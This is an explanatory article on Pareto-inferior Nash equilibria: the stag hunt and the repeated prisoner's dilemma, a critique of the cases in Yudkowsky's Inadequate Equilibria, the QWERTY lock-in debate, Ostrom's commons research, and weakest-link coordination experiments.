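# Pareto-Inferior Nash Equilibria and Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

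## The game theory: stable outcomes that everyone would prefer to leave

A Pareto-inferior Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which no member of a group can do better by acting alone, even though another arrangement would be better for at least one member and worse for none. In the best-known cases, the other arrangement is better for everyone and is also stable, so a group that reached it would stay there. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of arrangement an "inferior equilibrium". The idea comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

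In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the result, so it can reflect pride or guilt as well as money. A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. One outcome is Pareto-inferior to another, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if the second is better for at least one player and worse for none.

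A Nash equilibrium is stable, but nothing in its definition requires it to be a good outcome. Eric van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, points out that an agreement without an outside enforcer can hold only if it is a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise somebody does better by breaking it. He separates this from two harder problems, both of which a group in an inferior equilibrium has run into: how players reach an equilibrium at all, and which one they reach when there are several.

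### The stag hunt

The standard example comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Men who hunt a deer together must all keep to their posts, but if a hare runs past one of them, he will chase it and care little that his companions lose the deer. The philosopher Brian Skyrms assigned payoffs to a two-person version in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). Each hunter chooses stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. In each cell of the table, your payoff comes first and the other hunter's second.

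| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both hunt stag. A hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 3, so neither switches. Now suppose both hunt hare. A hunter who switched to stag would drop from 3 to 0, so again neither switches. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the hare equilibrium is Pareto-inferior, because two hunters with 3 each would rather have 4 each. (There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, stag three times in four, but any small lean one way or the other tips the hunters out of it.)

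When one hunter goes after stag and the other after hare, the outcome is bad but is not a Nash equilibrium, because either hunter can do better by switching alone. The stag hunter can go from 0 to 3 by hunting hare, and the hare hunter can raise both payoffs to 4 by hunting stag.

If the other hunter will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag should still hunt hare, and that choice is neither selfish nor stupid.

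In their 1988 book on how players select among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the property that makes each equilibrium attractive. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two choices, this means that hare is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. For that player, the expected payoff is 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

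People may not choose stag even when they can see that it is better for everyone. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, illustrate this with a bet. If you accept, you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the best equilibrium for both of you, but you need to be 90 per cent confident in the stranger to break even. They expect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

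### More hunters, and more time

Adding hunters makes hunting stag riskier if the hunt needs all of them. Suppose there are ten hunters with the same payoffs, and the stag escapes if any one of them is absent. Each hunter still needs a 3/4 chance of success, which now depends on nine other people. If each of them joins independently with probability *q*, then *q* to the ninth power must exceed 3/4, so *q* must be at least about 0.97. Nine companions who are each 90 per cent reliable all turn up only 39 per cent of the time, which gives hunting stag an expected payoff of about 1.5. If the nine tend to turn out or stay home together, each can be less reliable and the chance that they all come can still exceed 3/4.

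Van Damme and Carlsson calculate how the threshold for hare to be risk-dominant falls as the group grows. A share of the stag is worth 1 and a hare is worth *x*. With two hunters, hare is risk-dominant when *x* is above 1/2. For larger groups, Harsanyi and Selten's method begins with an observer who has no idea how confident each hunter is that the others will join, and so expects each to choose stag with probability 1 − *x*. Hare is then risk-dominant when *x* exceeds (1 − *x*) to the power *n* − 1, the chance that all the others join. For ten hunters the threshold is about 0.18, so hare is risk-dominant even if it is worth only a fifth of a share of the stag.

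The figure is even lower in a slightly different model, where each hunter estimates the number of hares in the forest with a small error. A hunter who sees almost enough hares to make the stag not worth pursuing will suspect that someone else has seen a few more and will leave. A hunter who sees somewhat fewer will worry that the first hunter will leave, and so on down. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that this chain stops only when *x* falls to 1/*n*, a tenth of a share for ten hunters, however small the errors are. The result depends on everyone estimating the same quantity. If hares instead cross each hunter's path independently and rarely enough, the hunters can keep pursuing the stag even when hares are valuable.

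David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot. Skyrms takes up Hume's interest in how conventions grow slowly and asks whether a population that hunts hare could drift into hunting stag. In the simplest models it cannot. With random pairing and the payoffs above, hunting hare has the higher expected payoff whenever fewer than three quarters of the population hunt stag, so a few stag hunters do badly and nobody copies them. Occasional random changes of behaviour will eventually move the population to stag hunting, which requires three quarters of the hunters to switch. They will also move it back, and more easily, because that requires only a little over a quarter to switch. When such changes are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

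Skyrms finds ways out of the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare, though only in models. If a central figure deals with everybody and seldom changes strategy, the population hunts stag about half the time. Another way out is to let people choose whom they interact with. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle found that stag hunters then learn to seek each other out. If they do so quickly relative to how fast people change strategy, their success leads the hare hunters to switch to stag.

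### The prisoner's dilemma

Many people explain a group's bad outcome with a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting is better against a cooperator (3 rather than 2) and against a defector (1 rather than 0), so if they play only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

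In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is Pareto-inferior to mutual cooperation, just as hunting hare is to hunting stag in the stag hunt. But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the players have no better equilibrium to move to. Hunters stuck on hare need only come to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, even players who trust each other completely will defect, because a player who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, with a payoff of 3. To get them to cooperate, somebody has to change the payoffs.

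Repeating the game is one way to change the payoffs. Suppose each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, so the players can expect five rounds in total. Each player chooses one of two strategies: "always defect", or "cooperate until betrayed", which switches to permanent defection after the other player first defects. If both cooperate until betrayed, each gets 2 a round, for an expected total of 10. If both always defect, each gets 1 a round, for an expected total of 5. If one player uses each strategy, the defector gets 3 in the first round and the cooperator gets 0. Both then get 1 a round for an expected four more rounds, so the defector's expected total is 7 and the cooperator's is 4.

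| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate until betrayed** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **You always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The best response to a conditional cooperator is to cooperate conditionally too (10 rather than 7), and the best response to a defector is to defect (5 rather than 4). The repeated prisoner's dilemma is therefore a stag hunt. Skyrms gives the same construction with a continuation probability of 0.6. He reads it as a precise version of Hobbes's reply to the "Foole" who sees no reason to keep promises, which is that the Foole has forgotten about the future. But a Foole among other Fooles is right to defect, so cooperation still depends on each player trusting the other to cooperate.

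If the game continues after each round with probability *d*, conditional cooperation is the better choice when the other player will do likewise with probability above (1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.6, that threshold is 2/3, so defection is risk-dominant. When *d* is 0.8, it is only 1/4, and cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Below 0.5, the cooperative equilibrium disappears and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. So we learn rather little from the fact that people will meet again unless we also know how likely they are to do so and how much a player loses from a single betrayal.

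### Which stag?

Abram Demski builds on this result in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Demski argues that most situations people call prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, or involve reputations, enforceable contracts or players who know a good deal about how the others think. Any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium. Demski concludes that groups in these situations are usually stuck in a bad equilibrium, and that incentives don't inevitably lead everyone to defect.

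Demski then argues that the stag hunt is too simple, because there are usually many stags to choose from. In a repeated game, a player can threaten to defect forever unless the other meets some demand, and the demand need not be fair. If Alice cooperates only two thirds of the time but insists that Bob always cooperate, then with the payoffs above she averages 2⅓ a round and he averages 1⅓. Permanent defection would bring Bob only 1, so he does best to accept. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, generalises this example. If the players are patient enough, almost any division that leaves everyone better off than mutual punishment can be an equilibrium.

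The players must therefore settle on one equilibrium among many, and they will not all favour the same one. Demski gives the example of two friends who want to meet at a pub. They have different favourites, which each likes twice as much as the other pub, but both care far more about meeting than about where. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, and neither equilibrium is Pareto-inferior to the other, but if each friend holds out for their favourite, they won't meet. Demski's title refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) turned game theorists away from contests of pure opposition, such as chess. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his 2005 award, Schelling held that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflict with common interest. Demski thinks most failures of collective action are failed bargains of this kind.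 A party may even reject a change that benefits everyone, because accepting it would rule out another change that benefits that party more.

One reviewer of Demski's post argued that repetition does not sustain cooperation if the game has a known last round, or even a known upper limit on its length. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Since human lives are finite, the reviewer thought Demski's argument might hold only for very unusual players. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game is certain to end but nobody knows when, as with a constant probability of continuing after each round. If the length is known but very long, cooperation is still nearly an equilibrium, because no one can gain more than a little by deviating. The reviewer accepted the correction.

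Another reader tried the claim on five textbook prisoner's dilemmas. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race seemed to fit Demski's account well. Advertising by rival firms did not, because the firms cannot legally collude and so cannot bargain their way out. An athlete's choice to take drugs also looked like a prisoner's dilemma, but the negotiation over testing rules looked like Demski's game. The reader scored the post at four out of five. Five cases from one list, judged by one person, are not enough to show that the claim holds for most prisoner's dilemmas. The advertising case does show that the claim is weakest where people cannot talk.

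Demski also concedes that the comparison with hunting is loose in one respect. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector loses one round and then stops cooperating, like a hunter who can go back for a hare when nobody else turns up. This is why the example required a confidence of only 1/4. The comparison is closer when the commitment is large and hard to undo.

### Why a promise may not be enough

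Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that telling each other what they mean to do can fail to help hunters who lack only confidence in each other, even when the promised outcome is the best one for everybody. In his slightly modified version of the game, two stag hunters get 9 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 7 if the other also hunts hare and 8 if the other hunts stag, perhaps because there is less competition for the hares.

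Suppose a player says "I will hunt stag". A player who means it gets 9 if the listener hunts stag and 0 otherwise. A player who secretly intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the listener hunts stag and 7 otherwise. Both want the listener to hunt stag, so both will make the promise, and a listener who works this out learns nothing from it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". The listener still needs 7/8 confidence that the speaker will hunt stag before doing the same, and the promise hasn't raised that confidence.

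Aumann's argument does not apply to the 4, 0, 3 game, where a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does and has no reason to lie. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin doubted that it would hold in practice even for Aumann's own payoffs, since a speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting stag and so has reason to keep a promise to hunt it. The argument did persuade Harsanyi, whose 1988 book with Selten had ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. In 1995 Harsanyi cited it as a reason to drop payoff dominance and use risk dominance alone.

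Laboratory evidence falls somewhere between them. Charness had students in Barcelona play games with Aumann's structure. Both players chose the equivalent of stag 86 per cent of the time when one of them could first send a written message, against 16 per cent without messages. When the sender had to choose before writing the message, the figure was 38 per cent, and results varied greatly from group to group. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) had both players send messages and found much more fragile agreements. Players announced stag 81 per cent of the time but chose it 42 per cent of the time. Charness also got high coordination with their payoffs, using one-way written messages, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the gap. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it, would avoid the difficulty because nobody who signs one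 can end up hunting stag alone.

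## The argument and cases of Inadequate Equilibria

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks when you can expect to do better than the experts or institutions already working on a problem. Yudkowsky answers that it depends on what those people are competing for. You are unlikely to beat the stock market, because thousands of well-paid people are trying to. You have a better chance of spotting a central bank's mistake, or of finding a treatment your doctor hasn't heard of, if nobody with the power to act would gain much by getting it right. But you probably won't get rich from what you notice or be able to fix the problem for everyone else.

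Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and standard light boxes did not help. He found no studies of much brighter light, so he hung about 130 LED bulbs around their home, and her symptoms mostly went away. One recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, but Yudkowsky argues that the attempt was reasonable because researchers compete for publications and grants, and specialists were not competing to cure his wife.

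### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

A market is efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predict the average change in its prices. A share price may jump tomorrow, but if you could tell that it was likely to rise, so could a professional, who would already have bought the share and pushed the price up. Professionals can also push down the price of an overpriced share by selling it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less.

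Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable when nobody can knowingly get much more of the contested resource than the other competitors do. His example is a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers who expect a crash. The managers can decline to buy, but they cannot bet against the houses by selling them short, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. Prices are predictably too high, but an outsider cannot profit from knowing this. Any investor could buy a house that was predictably too cheap, so the town has few bargains.

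Adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one resource into another. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no obvious chance to do so remains unused. It can be inadequate at saving lives and still be inexploitable in money and prestige, because the people in it compete hard for both. Yudkowsky warns would-be reformers that if a system meant to cook omelettes cooks terrible ones, a better cook still can't expect to take it over, because its members win their positions by being good at something else.

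### Why one altruist may not be enough

Yudkowsky illustrates inadequacy with a model of academic research. Every project needs a researcher and a grantmaker. Researchers want citations, and somebody will take on any project that yields at least two citations per day of work. Suppose at first that grantmakers care only about health and will fund anything that buys a year of healthy life for $100. One neglected project would produce 1,000 healthy years per dollar but few citations. A single researcher willing to give up citations can get it funded. A second such researcher can take the next best project, at perhaps 500 healthy years per dollar, and the worst neglect soon disappears.

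Now suppose grantmakers want prestige instead. An altruistic researcher can no longer find anyone to fund the neglected project, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher to do it. Each problem sustains the other. An altruistic grantmaker and an altruistic researcher could still do the project together if they found each other, but Yudkowsky thinks academia is bad at matching them.

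Whether this is an inferior equilibrium depends on what the players want. If researchers and grantmakers both prefer the useful project, and each loses only if it tries without the other, they are in a stag hunt. If they care only about citations and prestige, they already have what they want, and the people who lose are the patients, who have no move in the game.

### Three causes, and the one that matters most

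Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, though he admits the sorting is somewhat arbitrary. In the first, the people who make a decision would gain little from making it well. In the second, they can't get the information they need because they can't tell which informants are honest. For example, a buyer who fears that a $10,000 used car has a hidden fault may offer only $8,000. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which makes buyers even more suspicious. Yudkowsky thinks warnings about medical dangers face the same problem, because so many people demand attention for so many causes.

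Yudkowsky's third cause, which he introduces with "above all", is the inferior equilibrium. He finds it frustrating when people cannot reach a better arrangement even though it would last. Their failure to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would not last, does not surprise him.

The book does not always keep to this distinction. Yudkowsky writes that usually "when things suck, it's because they suck in a way that's a Nash equilibrium". This claim is much weaker, because an arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium even when no better equilibrium exists. His economist character also describes industries' capture of their regulators as a coordination problem. The character explains that every citizen would benefit from better regulation, but none would gain enough to spend a lifetime fighting for it. This situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players.

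Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) had grouped such cases together even more loosely. Alexander took the name of an ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it to describe systems that everybody hates but keeps going. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of Yudkowsky's book, quotes the essay at length. Its examples include arms races and fish farmers who pollute a lake they share. Restraint is often not an equilibrium in cases like these, and Yudkowsky's contribution was to single out the cases where it is.

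### Websites, towers and hair colour

To count as an inferior equilibrium, a case should pass three tests. There must be another stable state, that state must leave somebody better off and nobody worse off, and anyone who moves towards it alone must lose. The last test is slightly stricter than the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that someone who moves alone does not gain. It excludes problems that a single official could solve without gaining or losing anything.

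The use of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, comes close to being a Pareto-inferior Nash equilibrium. Buyers and sellers each use it because the others are there. Yudkowsky imagines a better site called Danslist. Anyone who moves there alone finds nobody to trade with and goes back. If everyone moved at once, they would stay, and all the buyers and sellers would be better off, though the owners of Craigslist would not.

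The trap is weaker if people can use both sites, because a seller loses only a few minutes by also advertising on Danslist. A rival may also already have users, as Facebook did when it opened its own marketplace in 2016. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Inadequate Equilibria* gives a similar example, in which Uber is the only taxi app and a newcomer with twenty drivers can't attract passengers. In reality, Lyft competed with Uber, and many drivers worked for both.

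Yudkowsky's next example is a parable about university degrees. Only fairly intelligent and conscientious people can enter a magical tower, and entering it takes four years off their lives. Employers start to prefer people who have been inside, because this shows that they have those qualities. Soon employers demand a certificate, everyone wants one, and somebody fences off the tower and charges hundreds of thousands of dollars for entry. A second tower then opens with a lower fee. The most able applicants still choose the first, because employers pay more to people with its certificate, and employers pay more because the most able applicants go there.

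If everyone moved to the cheaper tower, employers would learn just as much and applicants would pay less. Only the first tower's owner, and perhaps those who have already paid for its certificate, would lose. But the larger waste is the four years, which the cheaper tower also requires. A world without towers might not be stable, because an able applicant could stand out by getting a certificate, and others would follow. Unless employers had a less wasteful test, there would be no better equilibrium that avoided the four years. The parable also assumes that people learn nothing in the tower, which is not true of universities.

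The example that best fits the definition comes from *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*. Suppose investors widely believe that successful entrepreneurs have red hair. A start-up needs several rounds of funding and fails if it misses one. An early investor who thinks the belief is silly will still avoid blond founders, because later investors may refuse to fund them. Those later investors may also think the belief is silly, but refuse because they expect the next round's investors to do the same. All the investors would do better if they ignored hair colour together, but any who did so alone would lose their money. Red-haired founders would lose an advantage, so not quite everyone would gain. The story is invented. When Yudkowsky asked venture capitalists about it, some recognised their industry in it and others had different explanations for the industry's failings.

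The chapter applies the same reasoning to elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. A voter who likes Carol best, but expects everyone else to choose between Alice and Bob, votes for whichever of those two is less bad. If all of Carol's admirers voted for her at once, she might win, and they would then have no reason to switch back. But Alice's supporters would be worse off. Unless voters agree about Carol, each side prefers a different equilibrium, as with the two pubs in Demski's example.

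### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky opens the book with the Bank of Japan, which in his view had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. He took stock prices as a sign that investors knew this too. The bank's governors would not have received a bonus for improving the economy, and nobody else could set the policy.

In Alexander's reconstruction of the governors' incentives, which uses made-up numbers, an orthodox policy earns them 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. An unorthodox policy also earns them 10 in a boom but loses them 10 in a collapse. They do at least as well with the orthodox policy either way, so they keep to it.

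This explanation attributes the Bank of Japan's failure to Yudkowsky's first cause, a decision-maker with little to gain. The failure was not an inferior equilibrium, because nobody had to coordinate with anyone to end it. In 2013 a new prime minister backed a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and the bank began to create money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3 per cent. But the bank had promised to raise inflation to 2 per cent in about two years, and apart from a spell when a sales-tax rise pushed up prices, inflation stayed below that until 2022. Japan's experience fits the claim that the old policy was too tight, but it gives less support to the idea that a better policy would easily have gained the country trillions of dollars.

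### Feeding infants through a vein

The book's central case concerns babies who cannot absorb food and must be fed through a vein. US hospitals had long used soybean oil as the fat in this feed, and many of the babies developed liver disease. Yudkowsky argues that soybean oil contains too much omega-6 fat and lacks the omega-3 fats that babies need. He quotes a popular book that puts the death rate on soybean oil at 30 per cent by the age of four. The same book reports a comparison of babies who already had liver damage. Three of the 42 who received fish oil died and one needed a liver transplant, while twelve of the 49 who received soybean oil died and six needed transplants.

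Omegaven, a fish-oil product, was already on the market in Europe. According to *Omegaven (fish oil triglyceride) from Fresenius Kabi* (2020), an article in the magazine Pharmacy Purchasing & Products, US doctors could give it to sick children on compassionate grounds from 2007. Yudkowsky describes parents who drove for hours every month to collect it from a hospital in Boston. In much of his book, he tries to explain why it was so hard to get. Voters had never heard of the problem, and doctors who used an unapproved product risked their jobs. Scientists would get little credit for the large trial that might have settled the matter, because journals and universities reward new discoveries more than replications.

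In 2018, the year after the book came out, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven for children whose bile flow was blocked because of intravenous feeding. The approval is narrower than Yudkowsky's argument. The FDA states on the 2023 label that nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease, or that its balance of omega-6 and omega-3 explains how treated patients fared.

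Researchers have proposed at least two other explanations. Soybean oil contains plant sterols, which may harm the liver. *Modifying Serum Plant Sterol Concentrations* (2019) found about 300 micrograms per millilitre of the most common one in a soybean product and none in Omegaven. The dose may also matter. US doctors gave less fish oil than soybean oil, and *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effect of Combination of Pure Fish Oil* (2019) suggests that the lower dose could account for some of the improvement. *Fish oil-based lipid emulsion in the treatment of parenteral nutrition-associated cholestasis* (2018) compared fish oil with a reduced dose of soybean oil and found no difference, though the study was small enough to have missed one. However, *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates* (2023), a pilot study, found that newborns who fell ill on a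 feed containing some fish oil improved on pure fish oil.

Yudkowsky was right that many American babies should have had easier access to fish oil, but he was too sure of the reason. Alexander went further and wrote that the deaths disappear when babies get the right formula, but even in the comparison Yudkowsky quotes, four of the 42 babies on fish oil died or needed a transplant.

The way the problem ended is also evidence against an inferior equilibrium. A commenter on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* thought the largest single obstacle was the manufacturer's decision not to seek US approval. Once the company sought approval, the FDA could grant it without any change in how journals choose papers or how people vote. The eleven years between the first compassionate use and the approval are good evidence of inadequacy, but they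 do little to show that everyone had to act at the same time.

Yudkowsky's earlier favourite example was hospitals' slow adoption of a five-item checklist that could at least halve the number of infections from tubes placed in large veins. These infections were killing 60,000 US patients a year. The case had a similar ending, with infections eventually falling by 43 per cent. According to a note in the book, one reason may have been a law in which Congress changed hospitals' payoffs by tying their federal payments to their infection rates.

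### Editors who resigned together

Scientific journals are a better test of the theory because scientists have repeatedly tried to leave them. Hiring committees favour people who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send those journals their best work, which keeps the journals prestigious. A researcher who publishes elsewhere looks weaker to employers, and a committee that ignores prestige ends up with staff whom everyone else considers weaker. Yudkowsky describes how Elsevier and a few other publishers bought leading journals and raised their prices, while unpaid academics continued to do the reviewing and much of the editing.

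Researchers and universities would be better off if the same journal had an owner that charged less, and this arrangement would be just as stable. Elsevier would be worse off, so if the publisher counts as a player, the present system is not Pareto-inferior to that alternative, and the dispute is partly about who gets the money. Elsevier's loss matters in practice because it owns the journal's name and has a strong incentive to keep it.

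In April 2023 all the academic editors of *NeuroImage*, a leading brain imaging journal, and its sister journal resigned, more than 40 people in total, because Elsevier had refused to lower the $3,450 fee it charged authors to publish a paper. The editors founded *Imaging Neuroscience* with the non-profit MIT Press, at less than half the price, and the new journal published hundreds of papers in its first two years. Elsevier appointed new editors and *NeuroImage* carried on, so authors who need an established name on their CV can still pay to publish there.

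The linguists who left Elsevier's *Lingua* in 2015 to found *Glossa* showed that a new journal could win over a field even while the old one survived. In 2024 the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* also left their publisher, Wiley, to start a journal that is free for both authors and readers. At the end of that year, nearly the whole editorial board of Elsevier's *Journal of Human Evolution* resigned.

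These resignations were easier than the theory suggests, because only a few dozen editors who knew each other had to act together. Much of a journal's reputation belongs to its editors, so thousands of authors could follow them one paper at a time without coordinating. The editors changed the price, but their new journals depend on prestige just as the old ones did. The resignations also did little about Yudkowsky's other complaint, that journals undervalue replications.

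### Obstructive people and invented explanations

Aaronson admired the book but doubted that its main explanation applies very often. He traced his own struggles with bureaucracies to their source and found that about two thirds were caused by one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off but chose not to. The same commenter replied that the book is mainly about systems that produce knowledge, where a single official is seldom the bottleneck. Aaronson estimated his figure from memory, and people may be more likely to remember disputes in which someone was clearly to blame. Still, the Bank of Japan and Omegaven cases both seem closer to his description than to a stag hunt.

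A defender of the book could ask why the obstructive official still has a job and find bad incentives one level up, but the problem with this defense is that it is always possible. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent an inadequacy story about almost anything. He recommends checking what each story predicts. For example, if babies were dying because their parents didn't care, few parents would have driven for hours to get fish oil.

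Reviewers thought Yudkowsky needed a stronger safeguard. Much of the book's later part attacks people who overuse the "outside view", judging your own case by how often people in your position turn out to be right. Alexander defends it with the example of his father, who came away from every sales talk convinced that he should buy a timeshare. He never bought one, because he knew that other buyers had been just as convinced and had regretted it. *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, also found the attack overdone and preferred the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to balance the outside view against the details of the case.

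### Did the typewriter lock us in?

Economists have argued for decades about whether markets get stuck with inferior standards. Paul David argued that they do in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), using the standard keyboard layout as his example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. A rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, was supposedly much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days.

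*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence. The Navy's comparison was badly controlled, and Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, retrained typists needed about 25 days of practice to regain their old speed, and QWERTY typists who then got extra practice improved more than the retrained typists did. Later research found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of a few per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that a large employer owned its machines and could train its own staff. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, such a firm could have profited by switching alone.

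David later answered that his subject was how early accidents select a standard, whether or not the result is inefficient. That is a fair defence of his history, but it does not help Yudkowsky, whose argument requires the standard to be worse than an available alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the most famous example of harmful lock-in is weak, though not that harmful lock-in never happens. They also showed that a claim of lock-in needs evidence about how good the alternative is and what it would cost to switch.

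### Communities that got out

Martin Sustrik complained that Yudkowsky explains how people get stuck but offers no way out. Sustrik's *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* turns to Elinor Ostrom, who spent her career studying how communities manage fisheries, pastures and water. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom described arrangements other than the usual remedies of private ownership and state control. The arrangements that last tend to have clear membership, rules suited to local conditions and made by the people who live under them, monitoring, and penalties that start small.

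Sustrik's main example is the groundwater beneath Los Angeles. Each user gained by pumping more, and the law made matters worse by basing future rights on past use, so lawyers told their clients to pump as much as they could. In one basin, users were taking 38 per cent more than the rain replaced. The city of Pasadena sued the other main users. Nobody could predict how a judge would divide the cuts, and within six months all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to share them in proportion. In a neighbouring basin, almost 500 parties took 16 years to reach a proposed judgment, at a cost of about $3 million. Spread over 50 years, that came to $2.50 a year for each acre-foot of water rights. Users in a third basin learned from the second and spent only about $450,000.

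Overpumping is a prisoner's dilemma, so these communities solved a problem that should be harder than escaping an inferior equilibrium. They had no better equilibrium to move to until the lawsuit changed what each stood to lose. But they had working courts, a known list of users, and a way to measure what each one took. San Bernardino County tried to copy them across a much larger area without first setting up places where users could talk, and abandoned the attempt in 1974 amid recall elections and public feuds.

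Conditions were far worse at Gal Oya, an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, where farmers spoke of past murders over water. Sinhalese farmers upstream took more than they needed, and mostly Tamil farmers downstream went short. Then a project sent in young organisers, mostly graduates from farming families, who began by getting neighbours to mend a gate or clear a channel together. Within a few months, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers were clearing channels that nobody had maintained for years. Sustrik suggests that there may be a way out of every bad equilibrium, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) points out that this research rests mainly on hundreds of separate case studies of success, each with its own account of what mattered. These studies show that communities can escape bad equilibria, even when their members have good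 reason to distrust each other, but they don't show how often communities fail.

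## Experiments on getting stuck and getting out

Experimenters can measure how often groups get stuck by having many groups of strangers play the same game. The best-known experiments of this kind use a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two choices.

### The weakest link

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had students choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

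It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever number it is. A student who goes one higher than the rest pays 10 cents and gains nothing, and one who goes one lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven equilibria of this kind, and everyone prefers the higher ones. If the lowest of the other choices will be either 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns more on average when the chance of a 7 is above one half. In a pair, you need to be just over 50 per cent sure that the other person will choose 7, but in a group of 15 you need to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the others, if they choose independently.

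Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, and the experimenters announced the lowest choice after each one. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the students' choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. From the fourth round on, the lowest choice was 1 in every group. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1.

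The students had understood the game. When the experimenters removed the 10-cent cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent chose it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell again, and within five rounds 84 per cent of the students were choosing 1.

Pairs did much better. Twelve of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium, though students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected the results of several such experiments. By the fifth round, 86 per cent of pairs were at 7, compared with 18 per cent of groups of three and none of the groups of six or more. Every group of eight or more was at 1.

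The collapse of large groups also depends on the rule that payoffs depend on the group's lowest choice. In a later version of the game, payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead, so one cautious player could not ruin the result for everyone. Crawford reports that groups of nine nearly always settled on whatever the median had been in the first round, rather than falling to the lowest choice.

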